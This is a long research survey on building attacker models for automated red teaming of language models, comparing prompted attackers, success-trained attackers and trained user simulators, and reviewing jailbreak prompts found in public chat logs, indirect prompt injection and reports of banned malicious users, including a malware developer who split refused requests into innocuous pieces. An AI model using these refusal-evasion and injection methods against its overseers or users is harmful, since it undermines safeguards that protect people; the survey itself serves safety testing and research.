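# Training red-team models to behave like real malicious users: methods, over-fitting and comparisons with prompted attackers

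## Background: simulated attackers and what they are for

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. OpenAI, in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), applies the term to any structured search for an AI system's risks, whether by people, software or both. In automated red teaming, one language model, the attacker model, writes the user's messages and tries to draw unsafe behaviour from another, the target model. Unsafe behaviour includes writing abuse, revealing somebody's private data or giving instructions for a crime. A convenient way to get an attacker is to tell an assistant model, a language model trained by its developers to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, to play a malicious user.

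Suppose the forbidden goal is to forge a parking permit. An AI assistant playing the forger will probably open with a full paragraph that gives a reason for needing the permit, names the city, asks for numbered steps and says thank you. After a refusal, it gives a new, well-argued reason. A real person might type five words, misspell one of them and forget to mention the city. He might add the missing details three messages later, after getting a useless answer, or he may stop replying.

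The example is invented, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast for users in general. People put in little effort, phrase things indirectly and reveal what they want bit by bit, while assistants playing users write orderly, cooperative messages. The evidence comes from ordinary users, so it is an assumption that malicious users write the same way. If they do, a test with an assistant playing the attacker may find failures that real users rarely encounter and miss common ones.

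### Attacker, target and judge

Before 2022, people wrote most test messages by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write them instead, in a three-step process that later studies have kept. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a classifier, or another language model with a list of criteria.

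The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, and the researchers trained a smaller model to recognise offensive replies and act as the judge. They gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. The judge flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies to half a million questions, or 3.7%. Attackers can also read each reply and write another message, continuing through a whole conversation.

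That 3.7% is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having drawn unsafe behaviour from the target. Such rates can be hard to compare across studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates usually count goals achieved rather than successful attempts, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. If each try independently works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 98%.

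The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which the inventors of one jailbreak (a method for getting round a model's refusals) reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, using the best of 392 responses per goal, and 31% for a rival method, using a single response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak. They sent it 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a great deal. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The researchers who compiled the requests had reported 31% from one try each, although with a different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps.

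Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two targets both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two targets. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only when the goals and the number of tries match and the judge errs in the same way on both targets.

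### How training shapes a model

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and it learns to predict how text continues. The resulting base model has no fixed role and, given part of a conversation, may continue it as either participant.

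Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of imitating examples. A person or a program scores each output, and the training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers commonly use both methods to turn a base model into an assistant, but neither is specific to helpfulness, so a tester can also use them to make an attacker.

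### Three ways to make an attacker

A prompted attacker is an existing model instructed to play a malicious user, with its weights unchanged. This avoids the expense of training, and the tester can change the attacker's goal by rewriting a sentence, but the model keeps everything it learned about being an assistant.

A success-trained attacker is a model trained further to make its attacks succeed more often. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from NVIDIA. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small assistant model, and gave it a goal, often with a concrete instance of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request. The attacker wrote a message, the target answered, and a judge model checked the answer against written criteria. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one 0, and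 a message in the wrong format −0.2.

Qwen3-8B with instructions alone had a success rate of 33.89% on the kinds of goal used in training, and the best trained version reached 85%. On goals left out of training, the rate rose from 20.87% to 29.35%. The 85% and 29.35% figures are hard to compare because the researchers used a language model to judge the familiar goals and fixed detection programs to judge the new ones. Within each set of goals the judge was the same, and training clearly helped on both, though much less on the new goals. The reward did not depend on whether a person would have written the message.

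A trained user simulator learns from real conversations to write the user's next message, given the conversation so far and usually an intent, which is a short description of what the user wants. Naous and colleagues trained their simulator, UserLM-8b, this way on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. This training does not reward the simulator for breaking the target, so if the people in the data tend to give up after one refusal, the simulator should learn to do the same.

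| Kind of attacker | Are its weights trained for the role? | What pushes it towards success? | What pushes it towards realism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted attacker | No | The instructions | The instructions |
| Success-trained attacker | Yes | The reward | Nothing, unless the tester adds a reward for it |
| Trained user simulator | Yes | Nothing, unless the tester adds a reward for it | The human messages it learned from |

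Being trained and being realistic are thus separate properties of an attacker. Two of the three attackers in the table are trained, but only one of those was trained at all in how people write. An attacker trained for success could easily be less lifelike than the prompted model it started from. A simulator's realism also depends on whom it is meant to imitate. UserLM-8b learned from a general population of chatbot users, so its training doesn't ensure that it writes like a fraudster.

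### Finding the worst failures and estimating the usual ones

The kind of attacker a tester needs depends on the purpose of the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), separates two aims that safety tests tend to mix. One is to see how a model behaves under stress, in situations that almost never come up in ordinary use. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release, and how often.

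Suppose all the conversations a model will have are sorted into kinds. For each kind, let w be its share of all conversations and p the probability that the model fails in a conversation of that kind. The overall failure rate is the sum of w × p over all the kinds. Estimating how often the model fails therefore requires both w and p, whereas searching for its worst failures means looking for a large p and can ignore w.

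Suppose an imaginary model fails in one of every 10,000 plain conversations and in half of the conversations that use a certain elaborate role-play, which appears in one conversation in 1,000. The overall failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, and most failures come from the role-play. A strong attacker that discovers the role-play will report a success rate near 50%, which is accurate for role-play conversations but overstates the failure rate in deployment by a factor of more than 800. A perfectly representative set of simulated users avoids this bias but can miss the role-play, because 1,000 conversations will more likely than not produce no failures.

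The strong attacker is the right choice when a single failure would be serious, or when one person's discovery can spread to thousands of others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as an "existence proof" because it shows that a failure can happen, not how often. Perez and colleagues' results show how little such an attacker reveals about frequency. After reinforcement learning, their attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, up from 3.7%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The weakness was real, but the 40% mostly measures how heavily the attacker exploited it. The coverage of failures, the number of distinct kinds of failure that a set of attacks reveals, may well have been better before the training.

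Even messages from real users give poor estimates if the tester picks them for difficulty. Williams and colleagues compared two sets of real user messages: prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and a plain sample of recent conversations. They used each set to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common after a new release and which would become less common. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, predictions from the difficult prompts had the right direction 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the plain sample. Since real users wrote both sets, accurate estimates require a realistic mix of conversations as well as realistic wording.

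People outside the companies cannot easily check the mix of malicious users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the harmful requests scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other and about 0.06 when compared with the real queries. They therefore differ from ordinary use, as one would expect of attacks. The comparison does not show how closely they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

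Kaur also calculates how much a test that finds no failures can prove. If a model fails on one in 1,000 requests of the kind tested, the 520 prompts of AdvBench will still produce no failures 59% of the time. A stronger attacker can help, but only if its results distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though its success rate against unsafe models, which a tester would be tempted to advertise, is still 90%.

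### Malicious users and planted instructions

So far the attacker has been the user, who wants something the target should refuse. AI agents, which read web pages, open files and use other software on a user's behalf, can also be attacked by outsiders. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from the user. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes an attacker trained largely for this kind of work, lists emails, web pages, code repositories and the output of software tools as possible hiding places, and the theft of sensitive data as a possible aim.

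According to *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attackers also have different goals for the two methods. They use jailbreaks to get severely unsafe output, but they can use injections to get anything the user did not ask for, even a reply in the wrong language. One fixed judge of harmful content therefore cannot score injections, and the tester needs a separate test of success for each goal.

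In prompt injection, realism also means that an injected instruction has to pass as part of an email or a web page, and records of how people talk to chatbots offer little guidance on that. Several of the strongest trained attackers were built for this setting. OpenAI, for instance, used reinforcement learning to train one to find injections against an agent that operates a web browser. Such results are good evidence of how rewarding success changes an attacker, but weak evidence of how a malicious user would behave in a chat.

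## Prompting an assistant to play a malicious user

To build a prompted attacker, a tester writes a prompt that has an assistant model write the user's next message. For the forged parking permit, the prompt could be two sentences, one telling the model to play a user and the other naming the permit as the goal. Testers can add a persona, which describes the user, and the conversation so far, so that the attacker responds to the target's answers. They can also have the attacker choose a tactic before it writes.

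### The parts of the prompt

The role instruction has to avoid triggering the assistant's refusals. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first told the model that it was a red-teaming assistant working for developers, then asked it to embody a persona. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) put the persona first, but the task was still to help developers write effective adversarial instructions. Both prompts present the attack as helpful work, which probably makes a refusal less likely. But they also keep the model in its usual role as an assistant, writing a question for developers instead of speaking as the person who wants the answer.

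The goal sets the subject and what counts as success. It doesn't specify how much the user reveals at once, how polite the user is, or how many refusals the user will tolerate, so the model falls back on its defaults. A persona supplies a job, an age, a place and perhaps a motive, but it still doesn't specify how such a person would type. Conversation history matters only for attackers that write more than one message. The attackers in *Persona Teaming* and *AutoRed* write single messages, so neither can show when a simulated user would give up.

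*Do No Harm* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these parts. Its attacker plays a client in psychological counselling to test whether a chatbot will endorse the client's harmful beliefs or plans. The prompt contains a client profile drawn from collections of counselling dialogues, samples of those dialogues as a guide to style, and a harmful goal recast as a symptom, such as expecting catastrophe everywhere. During the conversation, the attacker switches between four tactics: asking for reassurance, claiming expertise, presenting the harmful plan as rational, and speaking in metaphors. A second model scores several candidate messages and picks the one most likely to draw an unsafe reply.

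Against GPT-5.1, this attacker succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 44% for the best of four rival multi-turn attacks. Averaged over eight targets, it drew inappropriate sympathy in 44% of cases, while no rival exceeded 25%. It drew plainly harmful content in 27% of cases, slightly below the best rival's 29%. The persona and tactics thus mainly exposed a different weakness rather than drawing out more dangerous information. The attacker also picks the best of several drafts to improve its chances of success, which a distressed client does not do.

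### What personas add

Deng and colleagues built on RainbowPlus, an existing program that has a language model rewrite, or "mutate", harmful requests from HarmBench. Each rewrite follows a category of risk and a style of attack, such as misspelling. Deng and colleagues added a persona to the rewriting instruction. Two of their personas were experts (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor).

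In other runs, a model invented the personas. For each request, it wrote a new persona, scored it and the current persona from 0 to 1 on how well each suited the request, and kept the higher-scoring one. Every run produced 2,000 prompts, and GPT-4o served as rewriter, target and judge. The historical revisionist persona raised the success rate from 11% to 28%, a relative gain of 144.1% when calculated from the unrounded rates.

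*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six target models from three families, again with GPT-4o as rewriter and judge. The best gain fell to 68%. In the table below, word variety is 1 minus a measure of word overlap between prompts, so a higher number means less repetition.

| Persona | Success rate, GPT-4o only (2025) | Word variety (2025) | Success rate, mean of six targets (2026) | Word variety (2026) |
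|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.670 |

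Invented ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts in both tests but raised attack success only slightly. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did worse than no persona on the six targets. Two prompts can share no words and still expose the same weakness, so the variety scores do not measure how many different weaknesses the prompts expose.

The best persona, the revisionist, succeeds partly because it sets requests in the past, with openings such as "In the 1920s, how can we". RainbowPlus already had historical scenarios among its attack styles, and even without a persona, the words most typical of its successful prompts included "historical", "era" and "prohibition".

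In the 2026 study, Deng and colleagues suggest that stated motives make attacks more successful, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. But their expert personas included skills in persuasion and argument as well as motives, so a fair test would add a motive to an otherwise unchanged persona.

AutoRed starts from personas instead of seed requests. Diao and colleagues took personas from a public collection that language models had compiled from web text, and had Mistral Large write a one-line question for each, meant to draw out harmful content indirectly. They trained another model, the verifier, to predict how many of six small target models a question would jailbreak. The attacker then rewrote the questions with low scores.

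To isolate the effect of the personas, the researchers generated 100,000 questions with them and 100,000 without. The verifier gave a score of 5 or 6 to 373 of the questions written with personas, about 14 times as many as the 26 written without. Even with personas, fewer than four in a thousand questions scored that high. The finished collection was also more varied in meaning than the output of five methods that start from seed requests. On a scale where 0 means that all prompts have the same meaning, AutoRed's hardest set scored 0.83 and the most varied of the other five scored 0.67.

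That set succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best rival reached 75% and 10%. The comparison favors AutoRed because the set contains only questions that the verifier predicted would break all six small models. Some questions are also mild. In one, an engineer asks about overlooked security flaws in satellite communications. In another, from the easier set, a dog owner asks which home remedies can replace antibiotics. Many people could ask either for good reasons, so a target that answers has not necessarily failed.

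The personas behind the hardest set are mostly respectable. About half have advanced skills in their field, the largest group works in health care, and only 2.44% have a negative attitude. An assistant can easily write the kind of question a competent professional would ask, but imitating someone who means harm and hides it is harder.

### Refusals and flattened villains

An assistant can fail to play a malicious user. When Diao and colleagues tried different attackers on the same batch of 50,000 items, Mistral-7B produced 4,512 questions with a score of at least 5, Mistral Large produced 1,944, and Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none. The researchers attribute Llama's result to its stronger safety training, although the count does not distinguish refusals from tame questions. They also expect a shortage of suitable attackers as models become safer. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by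 using a version of Llama 3.3 70B modified not to refuse.

A model that accepts a malicious role may still play it poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's leading models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: virtuous, flawed but good, selfish, and villainous. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models then rated the performance. The score is 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T, where D is the sum of the penalties for lapses from character, M is the largest single penalty and T is the number of times the character speaks.

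The average score was 3.21 for virtuous characters, 3.14 for flawed but good ones, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the selfish ones. Among villains, characters described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish received the largest penalties. One scene called for a subtle contest between two scheming rulers, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving. An attacker that replaces scheming with open aggression would be a poor stand-in for a fraudster, who has good reason to sound pleasant.

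Changing the prompt hardly helped. Models scored 2.61 on villains when told they were the character and 2.60 when told to play the character. In models with an optional reasoning step, turning it on lowered the villain score from 2.59 to 2.57. The choice of model mattered more. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 on villains and Qwen3-Max scored 2.33, and a model's rank as a general chatbot was a poor predictor of its villain score.

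Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They compared finished models rather than one model before and after safety training, and they used language models to judge how convincing the villains were. Safety training doesn't obviously explain why virtuous characters described as loyal drew an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for villains described as manipulative. It is also untested whether the results carry over from fictional villains to people who misuse chatbots.

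### Assistant habits inside the model

Naous and colleagues found that assistants playing ordinary users are too orderly and cooperative. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this makes AI agents look more successful with simulated users than they are with people, because simulators keep going until they reach the goal, whereas real users often give up first.

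Jeong and colleagues looked for this assistant bias in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They sampled 720 conversations between people and chatbots, 30 for each of 24 kinds of topic. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small assistant model, generated two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. Another model discarded reflections that did not take the assigned point of view.

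For each conversation d, the researchers recorded the activations h at the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each reflection. The role vector v is the average, over all the conversations, of

h(d, user) − h(d, assistant).

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction largely cancels its topic and leaves what differs between the roles. The researchers then steered the model by adding the vector to its activations at one layer while it read and wrote:

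h′ = h + α‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the size of the activation, so α = 0.3 means a push 30% as large as the activation. The researchers stopped at 0.3 because stronger pushes degraded the output.

The model wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 everyday goals, without being told to sound like a user. A judge model scored the style of the requests from 1 to 5, based on how brief and informal they were and how gradually they revealed information. At layer 11, where the effect was among the strongest, the average score rose from 1.51 without steering to 3.76 at α = 0.3. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The steered model also scored higher than an unsteered model told to write like a user.

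When the goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model wrote one long sentence covering the manual, the parts, the tools and the need for a secure result. The steered model wrote a shorter message with a greeting, the name of the furniture and a request for guidance, but it still used correct spelling and included "please".

The researchers also extracted directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Most pointed away from the role vector, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative. The overlaps were modest, and a few traits, including patience, pointed the same way as the vector.

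**Giving up.** In the next test, the model read 735 real conversations from WildChat and predicted after each reply whether the user would quit. Steering at α = 0.3 raised the share of conversations in which it predicted quitting from 48% to 67%. Every conversation lasted eight exchanges, so predicting early quitting more often is not more realistic. The model predicted the correct exchange only 4.4% of the time without steering and at most 5.9% with it. At α = 0.3, it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first exchange.

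The researchers then had the model play a struggling student in whole mathematics tutoring sessions and compared it with the human students whose sessions it was imitating. A judge model labelled four behaviours, shown here as shares of the student's messages.

| Behaviour | Human students | Model, unsteered | Model, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstands | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
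| Makes a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Asks a clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated student asked twice as many clarifying questions as the human students and misunderstood about a sixth as often. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and barely changed the number of clarifying questions. Overall similarity to the human students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gain came from writing style, while the behaviour score stayed at 3.13.

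A detailed prompt did much better. The unsteered model scored 3.50 when the prompt told it to reason step by step and gave it a profile of the student and the length of the student's real messages. When the prompt included a profile of the student's writing style, strong steering (α = 0.3) lowered the score from 3.49 to 3.20, because it pushed the model towards a general user and away from the particular student in the profile.

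Jeong and colleagues also tracked how far the unsteered model's activations pointed in the user direction during 100 longer conversations. This measure declined over the conversations with all four prompts. A demographic profile gave the highest average but a steeper decline, which is a reason for caution about personas built mainly from age, occupation and religion. Across 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations, the measure correlated with similarity to the human students at 0.43, or 0.31 after allowing for message length. A decline therefore suggests that a simulator may be slipping back towards the assistant's role, but it does not show that the simulator has started giving help instead of asking for it. The study covers ordinary users and mostly one small model, so a simulated attacker pursuing a forbidden goal might drift at a different rate or not at all.

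### Which defects a better prompt removes

Critics call persona prompting shallow, and the messages it produces partly support this criticism. One successful prompt from the stay-at-home mother states the persona outright, beginning "How can I, as a concerned stay-at-home mom". AutoRed puts a self-introduction before every question. When Deng and colleagues asked a model to invent ordinary users, they had to stress the word "everyday" throughout the instructions because models tended to produce expert attackers anyway.

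They also showed a version of their tool to 11 people who test AI systems for a living. One thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking. The testers still found the prompts useful for ideas, and those who edited them more got more successful attacks, though 11 people are too few to support firm conclusions. In the original 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues don't claim the personas are realistic and describe them as sometimes stereotypical.

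But surface style is fairly easy to improve. In the tutoring test by Jeong and colleagues, the detailed prompt raised the similarity of GPT 5.4's writing to the human students' from 2.31 to 3.64, while similarity in behaviour rose only from 3.19 to 3.54. The improvement also depended on a profile and message lengths taken from the same students the model was imitating. A tester simulating a malicious user rarely has comparable information.

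Weakly aligned models and models with their refusals removed solve the problem of refusal, but it's less clear that they write more like people, because removing refusals may not undo the rest of an assistant's training. Xu and colleagues report that their attacker's dialogues were more natural than those of rival attacks, according to human inspection and to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Tidy prose usually has lower perplexity than misspelled prose, so a low score is weak evidence that an attacker writes like a person. A direct test would take one model, remove its refusals, and compare its messages before and after with those of real attackers.

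The defects that are hardest to correct are behavioural. The assistant asks too many clarifying questions, misunderstands too rarely, judges poorly when a user would leave, and becomes openly aggressive where a deceitful character would stay calm. A tester could try to correct some of these with instructions, such as telling the attacker to misread one answer in five and to quit after the second refusal, but would then need to know how often malicious users really do these things.

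## What records of real malicious use contain

A tester needs records of people who tried to misuse a chatbot, either to write such instructions or to train a simulator instead. The four main sources of these records cover different people.

| Source | Who is recorded | What they mostly wanted | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | Users who accepted publication in return for free access | Ordinary help; among flagged messages, mostly sexual content | People with a reason to avoid publication |
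| Jailbreak prompts shared online | People who write prompts for others to copy | A prompt that works for many requests, often for explicit stories | People who keep their methods private or need no jailbreak |
| Conversations by paid red-teamers | Hired testers with permission to attack | To complete an assignment | Anyone who intends to use the answer |
| Developers' reports on banned accounts | Users whom a developer detected, banned and chose to write about | Money, break-ins, propaganda, surveillance | Undetected users, and people who run a model on their own computers |

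### WildChat and the word "toxic"

WildChat, the collection UserLM-8b was trained on, contains about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WILDCHAT*) ran two free chatbots, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024 and published the transcripts. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing. About 59% of all conversations had only one exchange.

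The researchers used two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation tool, to look for unsafe content. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and Moderation flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, about a third of that total. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most of the flags were correct, so each tool misses a good deal of unsafe content.

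Of the user messages that Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies about 98%, if it covers the same messages.) Harassment, hate, self-harm and violence together made up the remaining 11.49%, or about 0.7% of all user messages.

A "toxic" label is a poor measure of malice because a toxicity classifier scores wording, while malice depends on what the person means to do with the answer. Detoxify's categories are insults, obscenity, threats, identity attacks, sexual content and severe toxicity, none of which covers fraud or malware. A fraudster who wants a courteous message translated for his victim gives the classifier nothing to flag. Someone who gets a chatbot to write an explicit story for his own amusement may break the provider's rules without intending to hurt anybody.

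A user who pastes an obvious scam email into a chat may well have received it rather than written it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to carry them out.

WildChat's users also selected themselves. Zhao and colleagues hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website popular with software developers, and people shared the link on Reddit. The researchers warn that the log may overrepresent developers and Reddit users. They add that anonymity may have attracted people with toxic requests, since nobody needed an account. But users had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their conversations, which would presumably put off a careful criminal. WildChat could therefore easily contain too much embarrassing material and too little criminal material.

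Toxicity rates vary a lot with how researchers collect the conversations. Moderation flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log, and 0.53% in Open Assistant, a collection written by crowdworkers. These rates don't measure how common malicious use is.

### Copied jailbreaks and hired attackers

Many WildChat users who tried to jailbreak the chatbot pasted in a prompt they had found online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 occurrences of the seven most prominent prompts. One of them, "Narotica", demands a sexually explicit interactive story; 211 users sent it 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. The better-known "Do Anything Now" was sent 2,337 times by 531 users.

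Fewer than 1,300 users sent the seven prompts, even assuming that nobody used more than one of them. That is about 0.6% of the addresses in the log. A simulator that gives every message equal weight in training would learn far more from these users than their numbers warrant.

Realistic malicious messages can be long and orderly as well as short and careless, because some users paste in copied jailbreaks. The Narotica prompt, for example, runs to several paragraphs of instructions, with rules and headings. An attacker that writes this way is unlike the typical chatbot user but quite like a person who pastes a jailbreak.

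The success rates, which range from 15.83% for Do Anything Now to 71.16% for a prompt called "JailMommy", are less informative because the researchers counted a success when either classifier flagged the chatbot's reply. This test would count an explicit story but probably miss calmly worded instructions for fraud.

A jailbreak prompt collected from a forum reveals even less about its users than one found in a log. It comes with no record of who used it, what they asked for next or what they did when it failed. Its author wanted it to work for strangers, so it is probably more general than a prompt someone would write for a single purpose.

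Paid red-teamers have the opposite limitation. A tester who hires them knows what they were trying to do and can ask for whole conversations, including long ones with many refusals. But they have permission to attack, so they don't have to worry about losing an account. They also have no use for the forbidden answer, so they have usually finished before the point when a fraudster would try it and, if it didn't work, come back to complain.

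*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) allows a rough comparison of these sources. The researchers had GPT-4 list the jailbreak tactics in each prompt, such as adding a disclaimer or presenting the harm as a joke. GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 tactics in prompts from public chat logs, 6.57 in a collection of 666 jailbreak templates, and 1.77 in a sample from HH-RLHF, a public set of safety-training conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model. The comparison favours the logs, because the researchers had already filtered them for prompts that worked as attacks. Still, crowdworkers hired to provoke a model seem to use simpler methods than people who jailbreak chatbots for their own reasons.

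### Human tactics in a model's words

The study's method, WildTeaming, is mainly meant to turn real users' tactics into new attacks. The researchers began with single-exchange conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M where Moderation had flagged either the user's message or the reply. They sent the users' messages to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

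The researchers read about 200 of these messages and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the rest. For each message, it restated the underlying request plainly, marked the passages that used a known tactic, and described any tactic that seemed new. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics. Merging those with similar descriptions left 5,688 distinct tactics.

WildChat yielded 3,903 distinct tactics and LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526, and only about 740 seem to be common to both. Some of the variety may come from GPT-4 describing the same trick in different ways, but a third log would probably add many more tactics.

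To make an attack, the program draws several tactics from the pool and prompts an ordinary language model, such as Mixtral, to apply them to a harmful request. Two classifiers discard drafts that are off-topic or no longer harmful. The attacks therefore use people's tactics in an assistant model's wording, and users may never have combined those particular tactics. The researchers measure naturalness by perplexity, which is as weak a test here as it was for Xu and colleagues' attacker.

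*WILDTEAMING at Scale* claims up to 4.6 times more diverse successful attacks than rival methods. To measure diversity, the researchers gave each method 30 tries at each of 159 harmful requests. Let Aᵢ be the percentage of requests for which the method found at least i successful attacks that differed from one another, with two attacks counted as different if their similarity in meaning was below 0.75. The diversity score is

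(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅) / 5.

A method that always finds one attack and never a second scores (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from existing jailbreak prompts, scored between 19.4% and 20.0% on four open models. WildTeaming scored between 87.2% and 89.2%, about 4.4 to 4.5 times as much. Across six targets, WildTeaming scored 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as PAIR, in which a language model revises its attack after each reply. An advantage near 4.6 times is thus a best case, and in these average scores it appears only against AutoDAN, which hardly ever finds a second attack.

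WildTeaming and PAIR differed much less in how often they found at least one successful attack than in the diversity of their attacks. WildTeaming had the higher success rate on four of the six targets and PAIR on two, by less than four percentage points each time. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of the requests and PAIR on 78.6%, but their diversity scores were 60.1% and 44.9%. The diversity score also counts different attacks on the same request, so it doesn't measure coverage of the target's failures. The number of distinct tactics among the successful attacks, 39 for WildTeaming and 29 for PAIR on GPT-4, is a closer measure, but it still describes the attacks rather than the failures.

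### What banned users did

Developers' reports describe people whose purpose is much clearer. OpenAI has published such case studies since February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks of accounts by October 2025. The users in these case studies are often nothing like the attackers in safety tests.

Some malicious users split a task into parts. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. The work spanned many conversations and several accounts. In a group of Korean-language accounts, each was used for only one kind of technical task, so even one account's complete history would show only part of the project.

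Much of the recorded activity is office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that posed as lawyers to defraud people who had already lost money to scams. The group most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its victims. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas for propaganda, but also had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove links and polish work reports.

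According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operatives targeting Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. The Iranian operation in the same story used AI mainly to produce content, and published almost 100 articles under seven invented authors.

The records also contain false pretexts, though these are usually meant to deceive the victim rather than the model. OpenAI banned accounts, probably based in China, that wrote to American officials and analysts in the name of a consulting firm. The accounts asked the model for concise, professional emails offering paid work. The cover story was meant for the recipients, but it would also have made the requests to the model look respectable.

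Other users made little effort to hide their purpose. Workers in a romance scam asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A user who wanted an article recommending Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize told the model that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. An attacker model trained only to conceal its purpose would not behave like these users.

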